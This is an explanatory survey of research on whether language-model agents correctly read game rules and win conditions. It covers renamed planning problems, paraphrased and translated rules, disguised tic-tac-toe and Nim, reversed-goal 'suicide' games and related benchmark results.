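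Świechowski and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, and it pointed out the missing rules. It hadn't mentioned them while simulating the game, but the prompt for that task left no room for comments. It got 95% of single steps in farmers right but only 30% of five-move sequences.

It's unclear whether this should count as bad reading. Whoever wrote farmers presumably meant players to keep their goods, so the models may have been closer to what the author wanted. But the game manager runs the text as written, and a player who assumes a corrected version will be wrong about the position. The same habit could lead a model to misread a goal. If a description of tic-tac-toe left out the diagonals, a model that put them back would play for a diagonal and complete it, but the game would continue. If the author had left them out on purpose, the model would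 have misread the objective by trying to correct the rules.

The models made a related mistake in two small versions of checkers. The starting position lists all the squares, including the unused white ones, but the rules carry over only the black ones to the next position. The white squares should therefore disappear from the position after the first move. The models often kept them, as if they were squares on a real board. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a perfect score on the next-position task in both games, but scored zero in both when it had to apply one move to the starting position.

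Models also proposed diagonal moves in battlebrushes, where pieces move only in the four main directions. The rule for legal moves uses a condition called `adjacent`, which the description defines elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that the models didn't follow the reference to that definition. They recommend checking a model's understanding of the rules before relying on it, and validating positions along the way. The farmers case suggests that checking understanding can be as simple as asking whether anything is missing.

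### No questions about the goal

None of the four tasks required the models to determine whether a game was over or what anyone had scored. Every prompt included the `terminal` and `goal` rules, but the models could ignore them. The study therefore provides good evidence about rule-following but very little about whether models read objectives correctly.

The 35 games include both ordinary Connect Four and a "suicide" version with the goal reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.000 on all four tasks in both games, but it could have done so without detecting that their goals differed.

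Some of the findings suggest where models might have trouble with goals. Across the 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when the rules for the next position relied on long chains of definitions (a correlation of −0.53 between its score and the depth of the deepest chain). Goal rules often rely on such chains too, as in tic-tac-toe. But games with deep definitions also tend to have more rules and conditions, which were also associated with lower scores, so depth may not be the cause.

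### Mystery Blocksworld

Researchers in automated planning were already renaming symbols in problems that do have a goal before this study. Their standard example is Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified towers. In Mystery Blocksworld, misleading English words replace the usual names. *EvoPlan* (2026) credits this version to PlanBench, a 2023 set of planning tests for language models, and also uses a version with gibberish names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of replacement names. In the first, the hand's four actions are attack, succumb, overcome and feast. A block "craves" the one it sits on, so to build a tower with A on B, a model has to make A crave B.

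A plan counts as correct only if every step is possible and the last one reaches the goal. These problems therefore test whether a model can use a renamed goal, though a model could also fail because it misread the action rules or planned poorly.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, varied the amount of renaming. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens each time:

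| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model's correct plans fell from 27 to 16, although the shortest solution to each problem stayed the same. With only 40 problems, the small rise at the end isn't meaningful. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to plans with malformed or impossible actions. Valid plans that built the wrong tower did not become more common, so the extra failures look more like trouble with the action rules than with the goal.

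Removing the names hurts newer models much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had one attempt at each problem, without tools. For comparison, the researchers ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Renaming does not affect such a planner.

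| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Blocksworld only, ordinary and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19, 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21, 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28, 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35, 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34, 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29, 29 |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved only about 6% fewer problems than with the original names, and nearly as many as the planner. It used much more reasoning to do so, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). But results depend heavily on the system. *EvoPlan* reports that language models planning on their own solved none of its Blocksworld problems with misleading or gibberish names.

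Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning also shows a weakness in renaming as a test, because the model regularly identified the domain from its structure alone. For instance, it recognised a grid with pushable objects as the puzzle Sokoban. It identified four of the eight domains this way, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. A model that recognises the domain can draw on everything it has learned about it, including the original names. The same could happen with chess in GDL, since few other games have 64 squares and that mixture of moves. Świechowski and colleagues take their results with renamed games as a sign that models didn't need to have seen similar descriptions in training, but that doesn't quite follow if a model can still tell which game it has been given.

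However, recognition doesn't seem to explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. After renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in the four domains that it recognised, down from 104, and seven fewer in the four that it didn't, down from 141.

### Arcade games with the rules in English

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has models play to win but keeps the names in the rules. It uses more than a hundred arcade-style games written in VGDL, the language that lists the conditions for winning and losing. Software translates each game's rules into English. At every step, the model receives this text, a map made of keyboard characters, a key to the map and the available actions, then picks one action. It has no memory of earlier steps.

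GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won 10.27% of its attempts over 118 games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues compared six models on six of the games. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, winning 80% of its attempts at Aliens and 52% at Sokoban, but none at Boulderdash. A conventional search program, which could try out moves in the game software, won all its attempts at Aliens and 56% at Boulderdash, but only 24% at Sokoban. These models are old and played without memory, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

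The way agents fail is more informative than their scores, because a win rate does not distinguish an agent that misunderstands the goal from one that understands it but cannot reach it. Agents often stood still or walked repeatedly into a wall between them and a key they needed, even when the prompt stated how to win. Li and colleagues describe such an agent as apparently aware of the goal but unable to find a path, which would mean it had not misread the rules.

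The prompts may have caused some of the losses. Besides the translated rules, they included an analysis of the game with advice on strategy. One sample prompt includes the advice to "avoid enemies (gems) unless necessary", although the game's map shows diamonds and enemies as separate things. An agent that read this prompt correctly and followed the advice could stay away from the diamonds.

Names also caused errors here. In some of these games, when the player's character picks up a key, VGDL replaces the object `nokey` with one called `withkey`. The prompt included both this rule and the updated map legend. o3-mini handled the change, but a Gemini model treated `withkey` as a new, unrelated object and often answered that the character had disappeared.

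## The same game in other words or another language

Rewording a game's rules without changing the game would not affect an agent that read English perfectly, just as changing the names in the rules does not affect a rule interpreter. The agent would judge every position the same way and play equally well under both wordings. Real agents' judgments and play do change, by an amount that depends partly on how much the text changes. But an agent that plays worse under a new wording has not necessarily misread the goal, because the wording may only have made good moves harder to work out.

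### Small changes of phrasing

Tests of instruction-following are a good place to look for the effect of a paraphrase, because a program can check whether each answer obeys. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models short factual questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They stated that requirement in many ways. These are some of the results for the eleven models in their main analysis:

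| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

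(The wordings with "no length other than" and "except" come from a second run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%.)

The three most successful wordings all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and two of them are double negatives, so negative words alone don't explain the low scores. The position of the number also matters. In a comparison on nine models, the plain instruction scored 54.9%, while an entirely positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%. When the task was to produce data in a strict format instead of a set number of words, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive one.

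The instructions that the models failed to follow are clear enough. Five people judged what each one required, and all five agreed that "no length other than N words" means exactly N. The size of the errors helps show whether the models misread them. Dividing the average error by the share of failed answers shows that failed answers to the plain instruction missed by about 1.4 words on average. The figure for "do not use more or fewer than" is 1.6, which looks like ordinary miscounting. For "avoid using any number of words other than" it is 4.2, so at least some of those answers probably weren't attempts at the right number.

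Another test supports the same conclusion. Zhan and colleagues told models to use a given word exactly once. The models left the word out of 22.8% of answers when the instruction was worded positively and 58.9% when it was worded with "avoid". This would be expected if the models took "avoid" to apply to the word itself.

Ordinary rephrasing reduces performance less. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write three rewordings of each of 541 prompts from a standard benchmark. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, and it followed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. With six more variants, which added an irrelevant requirement or changed the task slightly, it followed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases.

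Those drops look worse than they are, because a model is less likely to pass all four versions of a task than any single one. If GPT-5 had failed 4.1% of prompts at random, it would have passed all four versions only about 85% of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures must have clustered on the same tasks, and some tasks seem to be hard for it in any wording.

More reasoning usually helped in that study, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also reports mixed results for models that judge whether a robot has followed an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's verdicts more consistent across paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to wording. Averaging verdicts over several paraphrases reduced both inconsistency and errors.

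There is also evidence that models can respond consistently to reworded prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested paraphrases of prompts that posed small dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and 262 remained after automated judges removed the doubtful ones. Across four models, the paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices. Choosing between two options requires no careful counting, so clumsy wording is less likely to affect the answer.

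An agent's invariance rate is the share of cases in which its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. A high rate doesn't by itself show that the agent reads well. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which tests robot controllers that take written instructions, points out that a paraphrase also won't affect a controller that ignores its instruction. The way to check is to give the controller the instruction for a different task and measure how much of its success it loses. A controller called OpenVLA lost 97–100% of its success on every set of tasks. A variant, OpenVLA-OFT, depended on the instruction only where it couldn't tell from the scene which task to do. An agent that ignored a page of tic-tac-toe rules and played from memory would have a perfect invariance rate.

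### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, change what the game appears to be about. Their test platform, PlyBench, includes isomorphic games, which look different from the original but have the same tree of moves and outcomes. It has four disguises for tic-tac-toe:

- Hidden: players place B and W instead of X and O, and the rules never name the game.
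- Magic square: players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.
- Shifted square: the numbers run from 6 to 14, and the three must add up to 30.
- River story: two players each want to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps. They take turns to claim jump lengths from 1 to 9, and a player wins by holding three lengths that add up to 15.

To see why the number game is tic-tac-toe, write the numbers on the board like this:

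```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. There are only eight ways to choose three different numbers from 1 to 9 with that sum, and the board has eight lines, so the winning trios are exactly the lines. Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre. A player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to take 8, and the opponent has to claim it first. Adding 5 to every number adds 15 to every line, which gives the version with a target of 30.

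Nine models played 100 games of each version against an opponent that never makes a mistake, moving first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if perfect play allowed it, and left out positions in which every legal move was equally good. The models ran at high reasoning effort wherever the provider offered that setting. The table shows the share of optimal moves:

| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Magic square | Shifted square | River story |
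|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.703 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.779 | 0.835 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.953 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.949 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.981 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
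| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.957 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.959 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely invariant to how the game is presented. This fairly describes five of the nine models, which never fell more than about two points below their ordinary score. The other four lost between 9 and 25 points in at least one disguise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about 4 mistakes per 100 moves in the ordinary game and 30 in the river story, and Qwen 3.5 went from 5 to 28. Those two declines, and GPT-OSS's in the shifted square, are too large to be due to chance. Rada and Lisý acknowledge the declines but call them idiosyncratic because no disguise hurt every model.

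Some scores rose. Every model did at least as well with the magic square as with the ordinary board, and GPT-5 mini rose from 0.922 to 0.971 in the shifted version, though its margins of error overlap, so that rise could be luck. Rada and Lisý think the magic square helps because it is a famous puzzle. Checking whether three numbers add up to 15 may also be easier for a language model than spotting a diagonal on a text board.

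The researchers also searched summaries of the models' reasoning for the name of the hidden game, and measured how much text the models generated per move, in tokens:

| Model | Named it, shifted square | Named it, river story | Tokens per move, ordinary | Tokens per move, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42% | 48% | 7,248 | 15,518 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 26% | 19% | 2,245 | 8,825 |
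| GPT-OSS 120B | 54% | 74% | 4,220 | 6,484 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 86% | 1,899 | 5,462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 76% | 5,069 | 11,962 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 63% | 44% | 2,471 | 4,923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 71% | 807 | 3,588 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 98% | 876 | 2,172 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 76% | 3,772 | 13,868 |

These percentages are minimums, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in only 49% of its summaries for the hidden version, even though that version barely disguises the game.

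Rada and Lisý use the naming rates to argue that the models' mistakes come from reasoning during play rather than from badly remembered strategies. Their best example is Flash Lite, which named the game in a quarter of its summaries for the shifted square and still played almost perfectly. The river story fits their argument less well, because the three models that named the game least often there were among the four that played worst. With nine models that could be a coincidence, but recognising the game may well have helped.

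Neither explanation settles whether any model misread the goal, but comparing pairs of disguises helps. The shifted square differs from the magic square only in its numbers, so the likely causes of GPT-OSS's fall from 0.901 to 0.779 between them are harder sums and the loss of a familiar puzzle. The river story uses the same numbers and total as the magic square, yet Flash Lite fell from 0.991 to 0.703 and Qwen from 1.000 to 0.721. Harder sums can't explain these drops, and Flash Lite's play in the shifted square shows that it didn't need to recognise the game to play well.

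That leaves the story, which is easy to misread. Suppose a player has claimed 1, 2, 5 and 8. Three of those lengths (2, 5 and 8) add up to 15, so the player has won. But someone who pictures a person jumping across a river might add up all four, get 16, and conclude that the jumper had overshot. The same reader might think that 6 and 9 already make a crossing. An agent with either idea would have misread the objective in the sense used here. But these models may have understood the rule and lost track of it while translating jumps back and forth. Nobody asked them which sets of jumps win, and a question or two about that would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

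Harder computation can cause drops of a similar size. With the ordinary rules, GPT-5 mini found 92% of the optimal moves at high reasoning effort and 76% at low effort, though it read the same text. The drop was larger in Connect Four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, so they evidently understood the objective. Against a Monte Carlo tree search they won none, and lost after making only about ten moves each on average.

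PlyBench also disguises Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles. In this version, whoever takes the last stone loses. In one disguise, players dim light bulbs; in another, they help four characters escape from a grid; in a third, they add stones until every pile reaches a target size. Only the third noticeably lowered scores, and the drops were small. GPT-OSS fell from 0.980 to 0.917, and Flash Lite from 1.000 to 0.954.

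In this game, the share of optimal moves is a poor measure of whether an agent has read the goal correctly. An agent that thought taking the last stone won the game would play the same moves as a correct one until only one pile had more than one stone left, and would then make mistakes. Whole-game results are more useful. Six of the nine models won all 50 of the ordinary Nim games that they could win against perfect play, which they couldn't have done if they had read the goal backwards.

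### A grudge on an unchanged board

A prompt can also keep the rules the same and add information about earlier play. Ludo is a race game in which each player rolls a die and tries to bring four pieces home, and can capture opponents' pieces by sending them back to the start. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) showed six models 40 Ludo positions, each in two versions. In one version, the model read that there had been no earlier conflict. In the other, it read that a particular opponent had captured one of its pieces earlier in the game. The board, the dice roll and the win condition were the same, and both prompts asked for the best legal move to win.

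Qwen-Plus changed its move on 33% of the boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20%. The other four changed theirs on 0% to 6%. With only 40 boards, these figures are rough, and the true rate for Qwen-Plus could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the changes may also be noise, since hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even on their most predictable setting.

Revenge explains only part of the change. Qwen-Plus made the retaliatory capture on 68% of the boards with the neutral note and 80% with the grudge note, so most of its changes must have been swaps between other moves or have cancelled each other out. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B retaliated more than 80% of the time with either note, perhaps because the capture was often a good move anyway.

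A model can respond this way without misreading the goal. Like the polite agent that lets its opponent win, it may understand what the rules reward and still capture out of spite. Or it may treat the earlier capture as a clue that this opponent is dangerous, which would be a judgement about how to win. The search program that Jain and Kumar used for comparison ignores the history, so either response counts as a mistake when compared with the program's moves.

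Direct advice about style had erratic effects too. When it had to choose between capturing a piece and moving to safety, Claude 3.5 Haiku captured 66% of the time with no advice and 88% of the time when told to play cautiously. The study tested older models and only single moves. But irrelevant or equivalent text can also change an agent's choices outside Ludo. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that presenting the same rules in an equivalent way could change later actions in a simulated race between AI companies.

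### What translation can do to a win condition

A translation replaces all of the original words, whereas a paraphrase usually keeps most of them. A win condition often depends on one or two small words that don't have exact counterparts in the other language. Four problems are easy to foresee.

Negation is the most dangerous part of a rule to reword or translate, because losing it can reverse the result. Some languages also use words that look negative but aren't. In French, "avant que l'adversaire ne ferme une ligne" means "before the opponent closes a line", but a careless reader could take the "ne" to mean that the opponent doesn't close one.

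Quantifiers such as "any" and "all" determine how much a player has to do. "The first player to get any piece home wins" describes a short race. The French "toute pièce" can mean "any piece" or "every piece", and the second reading makes the race a long one.

Translators can also get the order of play wrong. In English, "the player to move" is the one whose turn it is, and "the last to move" is the one who made the final move. When the stones run out in two-player Nim, these are different players, so a translator who confuses the two phrases swaps the winner and the loser.

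Finally, a number in a rule can be a minimum or an exact amount. A common Chinese phrase for "five or more" is literally close to "five and above". Translating it into English as "more than five" excludes a line of exactly five, which wins at gomoku.

An agent that correctly reads a bad translation will pursue the wrong goal, so researchers can blame the agent only if they know the translation is accurate. Studies have varied in how carefully they ensure this. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) used automated tools to translate the game texts into Arabic and Vietnamese, and had native speakers adapt the descriptions of the agents' personalities. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which covers five languages, had a native speaker edit each machine-translated game text.

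Both use games from economics, in which the players receive payoffs and nobody wins outright. According to Pham and colleagues, a later study in this line of work found that the amount of cooperation varied with the language. Two players who understand the payoffs equally well can still differ in how far they trust each other, so this variation isn't evidence of misreading.

### The same agent in eight languages

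In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had each model play against itself, giving the two copies the rules and board in different languages. They used six games, including tic-tac-toe and Nim, and eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and board symbols, coordinates and move format stayed the same across languages. If language made no difference, each copy would win as often as it lost. Over more than half a million games, English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest.

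They measure a language's strength by its margin, which is wins minus losses as a share of all games, averaged over the other languages. In tic-tac-toe, the margins of the best and worst languages differed by 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the model. In Nim, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.02 for Gemma 4 E4B.

Their most useful experiment varied the language the model reasoned in separately from the language of the rules. German was Gemma's weakest language for tic-tac-toe, with a margin of −0.22. When the rules and board stayed in German but the model reasoned in English, the margin rose to +0.20, which closed 89.4% of the gap to the +0.25 it achieved with everything in English. The model must therefore have understood the goal well enough from the German text, and most of the loss came from reasoning in German. The same switch closed 60.5% of the gap in a simplified version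 of the board game Tak. In a small poker game with Chinese rules, reasoning in Spanish or French closed less than half.

Nim is another example of a problem with reasoning rather than with reading the rules. It has a known formula for perfect play, which Qwen and Ministral 3 mentioned much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the remaining mentions came from the few games in which the model switched to a Latin script partway through its reasoning.

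One finding does look like a misunderstanding of the goal. In Arabic and Hebrew, the models lost tic-tac-toe mostly to columns and diagonals, and they often described sets of squares as lines when they weren't. Reading the board from right to left wouldn't explain this, because the mirror image of a line is still a line. The models could have misread the objective and consistently counted the wrong squares as a win, or they could have understood it and only occasionally lost their place on the board. Cheng and colleagues report how often each kind of line caused a defeat, but those counts don't show which happened. All three models are also very small, with three or four billion parameters, and larger ones may not have these problems.

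### Whose mistake is it?

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison across languages, tests bigger models. Nine models played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In most of the games, players have to describe, guess, negotiate or navigate using words. The study builds on clembench, a collection of such games. The code that runs a clembench game is independent of language, so only the text shown to the players needs translating (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025, *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*).

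GPT-5.2 translated the prompts, the feedback messages and the patterns that the software uses to recognise a valid reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared them with the originals and corrected errors. Native speakers checked six of the languages and needed to change little. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of games that a model completed without breaking the format with how well it did in those games. These are the scores for some of the models and languages:

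| Model | English | German | Spanish | Romanian | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 57.9 | 52.9 | 43.0 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 45.1 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Hakimov and colleagues argue that translation matters less in these games than in a translated exam, because it affects only the interface. The software checks success against the game's formal rules, which a translation error can't change, but an error can still mislead players about the goal. If the Maltese prompt described the wrong goal, for example, the software would still apply the original one and mark down every player who followed the prompt.

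GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, so the Maltese text can't be badly wrong, and Mistral's score of 12.3 must be mostly due to the model itself. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse in Spanish and Romanian than in Maltese, which looks odd because far more Spanish text than Maltese is available to learn from. The cause may be the translated material, or word lists that happen to make the guessing games harder. Native speakers didn't check the Spanish or Romanian, and each model had only one run per language.

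*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) takes another approach, using a negotiation game. The researchers first test the agents' competence in each language by having all the players use that language. They then split the players into two language groups and put a translation system between them. If the agents play well within each language but worse across the two, the translation system is probably the cause.

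Back-translation is cheaper than review by native speakers, and Cheng and colleagues relied on it for the languages in their collection that native speakers hadn't checked. One model translates the rules into another language and back into English, and a second model compares the result with the original. This catches many errors but can miss ambiguous translations. For example, "any piece" could become "toute pièce" in French and be translated back as "any piece", even though a French reader might understand it as "every piece".

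No published study appears to have tested the effect of translating only the win condition. These experiments translate the whole text, so a lower score could come from misreading the goal, the legal moves or the reply format, or from reasoning in a different language. Researchers could translate only the sentence about who wins, leave the other rules in English, and ask the agent to score finished positions as well as play.

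## A familiar game with a changed objective

Another test changes the goal of a familiar game but keeps nearly all of the text of its rules, the opposite of rewording or translating them. In tic-tac-toe, changing one word turns "three in a row wins" into "three in a row loses". An agent that reads the sentence will avoid lines, while one that recognises tic-tac-toe and plays from memory will keep making them.

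A reversed-goal variant keeps a game's original moves but makes the original winning outcome a loss. A language model playing on its own, unlike CadiaPlayer, has no rule interpreter to give it the new scores. It has also probably seen far more text about ordinary Connect Four than about a version in which four in a row loses.

### The "suicide" files

Public GGP repositories contain pairs of this kind. The 86 descriptions collected for *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* include both ordinary and "suicide" versions of Connect Four, Othello, dots and boxes, Breakthrough, Pentago and a large tic-tac-toe. They also include a file called `checkers-newgoals`, whose name suggests that it differs from ordinary checkers only in its scoring.

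Reversing a goal in GDL takes very little editing. In the tic-tac-toe description given earlier, only four of the seventeen rules have to change:

```
Usual game                  Reversed game
goal(x,100) :- line(x).     goal(x,0)   :- line(x).
goal(x,0)   :- line(o).     goal(x,100) :- line(o).
goal(o,100) :- line(o).     goal(o,0)   :- line(o).
goal(o,0)   :- line(x).     goal(o,100) :- line(x).
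```

The definition of a line stays the same, as do the legal moves, the end of the game and the score for a draw.

The same edit can be made to chess, but it makes a dull game. In the goal rules that Schiffel and Thielscher print, White scores 100 if there is a checkmate and it is Black's turn. If that 100 becomes a 0 and the other scores change to match, a player who gives checkmate loses. Players can nearly always avoid giving checkmate, so most games would presumably be draws.

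Suicide chess as people play it solves this problem by changing the moves as well as the goal. Under the *Suicide Chess Rules* on one help page, players must capture whenever they can and may not castle, the king is an ordinary piece, and a player who loses every piece wins. These changes improve the game but make it a worse test of whether a model has read the goal correctly, because a model that plays badly might be pursuing the opposite goal or failing to apply the capture rule.

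Even a clean pair of files can mislead. Świechowski and colleagues never asked their models who had won, so reversing the goal shouldn't have affected the answers. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on one suicide file when it had to work out the position after a few moves from the start:

| Moves from the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tic-tac-toe, exact answers | 100% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
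| Suicide version, exact answers | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

When the prompt supplied the current position, the same model got every next position right in both games, so its trouble was probably with deriving the starting position or writing it in the right format. If the researchers had asked only who won, this problem could easily have been mistaken for a misread goal. A test with reversed files therefore also needs some control questions about moves and positions.

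### Three in a row loses

Reverse tic-tac-toe is a draw if both sides play well, and the first player can easily secure at least a draw. According to Plus' *Tic-tac-toe, the other way around!* (2014), X does this by taking the centre and then always playing directly opposite O's last move. For example, if O takes the top left corner, X takes the bottom right.

There are two kinds of line to check:

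- Four lines run along the edges of the board. If X ever completed one, O would already have completed the opposite edge one move earlier and lost.
- Four lines pass through the centre, and each contains two squares opposite each other. O always takes one square of such a pair and X the other, so X can never hold both.

(Plus gives only the first argument, which doesn't cover lines through the centre, because each of those is its own mirror image.)

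Under the usual rule, O can beat this strategy by taking the three squares of the top row. X copies each move along the bottom row, one move behind, so O wins on the sixth move of the game. A plan that can never lose under one goal can therefore lose quickly under the other, although the board and the legal moves are identical.

A diagnostic position is a position in which two readings of the goal recommend different moves. Here is one with X to move:

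```
X X .
X O .
O O .
```

X has three choices, all in the right-hand column:

| X's move | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | X wins at once | X loses at once |
| Middle right | X loses | X wins |
| Bottom right | X loses | X loses |

If X takes the top right, X completes the top row, which wins under the usual rule and loses under the reversed rule. If X takes the middle right, either remaining square completes a line for O, one along the bottom and the other on a diagonal, so O wins under the usual rule and loses under the reversed rule. If X takes the bottom right, O wins under the usual rule by completing the diagonal. Under the reversed rule, O takes the middle right instead, and X loses by having to complete the top row.

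The third option makes the position more useful. An agent that knows the new goal but doesn't look far ahead might pick the bottom right, where the loss comes two moves later. Failing to look far ahead doesn't explain picking the top right, which loses immediately. But an agent that moves at random will pick the top right a third of the time, so a result from one position is weak evidence.

Many positions don't reveal how an agent reads the goal. The centre, for example, is a good opening square under both rules. Connect Four has the same difficulty. Victor Allis showed in 1988 that the first player can always win by starting in the middle column, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. That result doesn't cover the suicide version, but the middle column might be a reasonable opening there for other reasons. A corner in Othello should be more informative. Nobody can flip a disc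 in a corner, which makes it an asset to a player who wants the most discs and usually a burden to one who wants the fewest.

### From swapped knights to new winning shapes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks, such as adding numbers in base 9 or judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The models generally did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary tasks. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed condition. Those models are long out of date, and the chess task changed the starting position, not the objective. But the design still makes sense for testing changed objectives, with each familiar task paired with an altered one and a separate check that the model has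 noticed the change.

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the winning condition. Its 412 questions cover ordinary tic-tac-toe and three new games. One uses two grids that share a column. Another uses a 5×5 board, on which a player wins by forming a small square, upright or tilted, with four stones. In the third, players put stickers on the corners of two adjoining cubes and win by getting four "on the same plane on either cube". Each question describes the moves so far and asks for the best next move, which wins at once, blocks the opponent or creates two threats.

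Two of the strongest models of early 2025 answered each question once:

| Game | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Two grids | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Squares | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Cubes | 52.2% | 58.9% |

With about 100 questions per game, differences of a few points mean little, but the cubes were clearly harder. The new winning shape on the 5×5 board barely lowered o3-mini's score.

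Mishra and colleagues also tested smaller open models and compared the results by type of question. In every game except the cubes, these models did best when they could win at once, worse when they had to block, and worst when they had to create two threats. This suggests that they mostly knew what a win looked like but had trouble planning for one. With the cubes, they did about equally badly on all three types, which would make sense if they often failed to recognise a win.

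The wording may be part of the problem. One of the benchmark's sample solutions counts four corners on a diagonal slice through a cube, though most people would probably think first of the cube's faces. If all such slices count, only 11 of the 23 winning sets of four corners are faces, so a model that read "plane" as "face" would miss the other 12. It may also be hard to picture two cubes from a list of lettered corners, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

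A correct move can also come from faulty reasoning. In one published answer about ordinary tic-tac-toe, a model called LIMO chose the right square for Bob, creating two threats. It then reasoned that Alice would block one and the game would be drawn, overlooking that Bob could complete the other line. The benchmark marked this answer correct.

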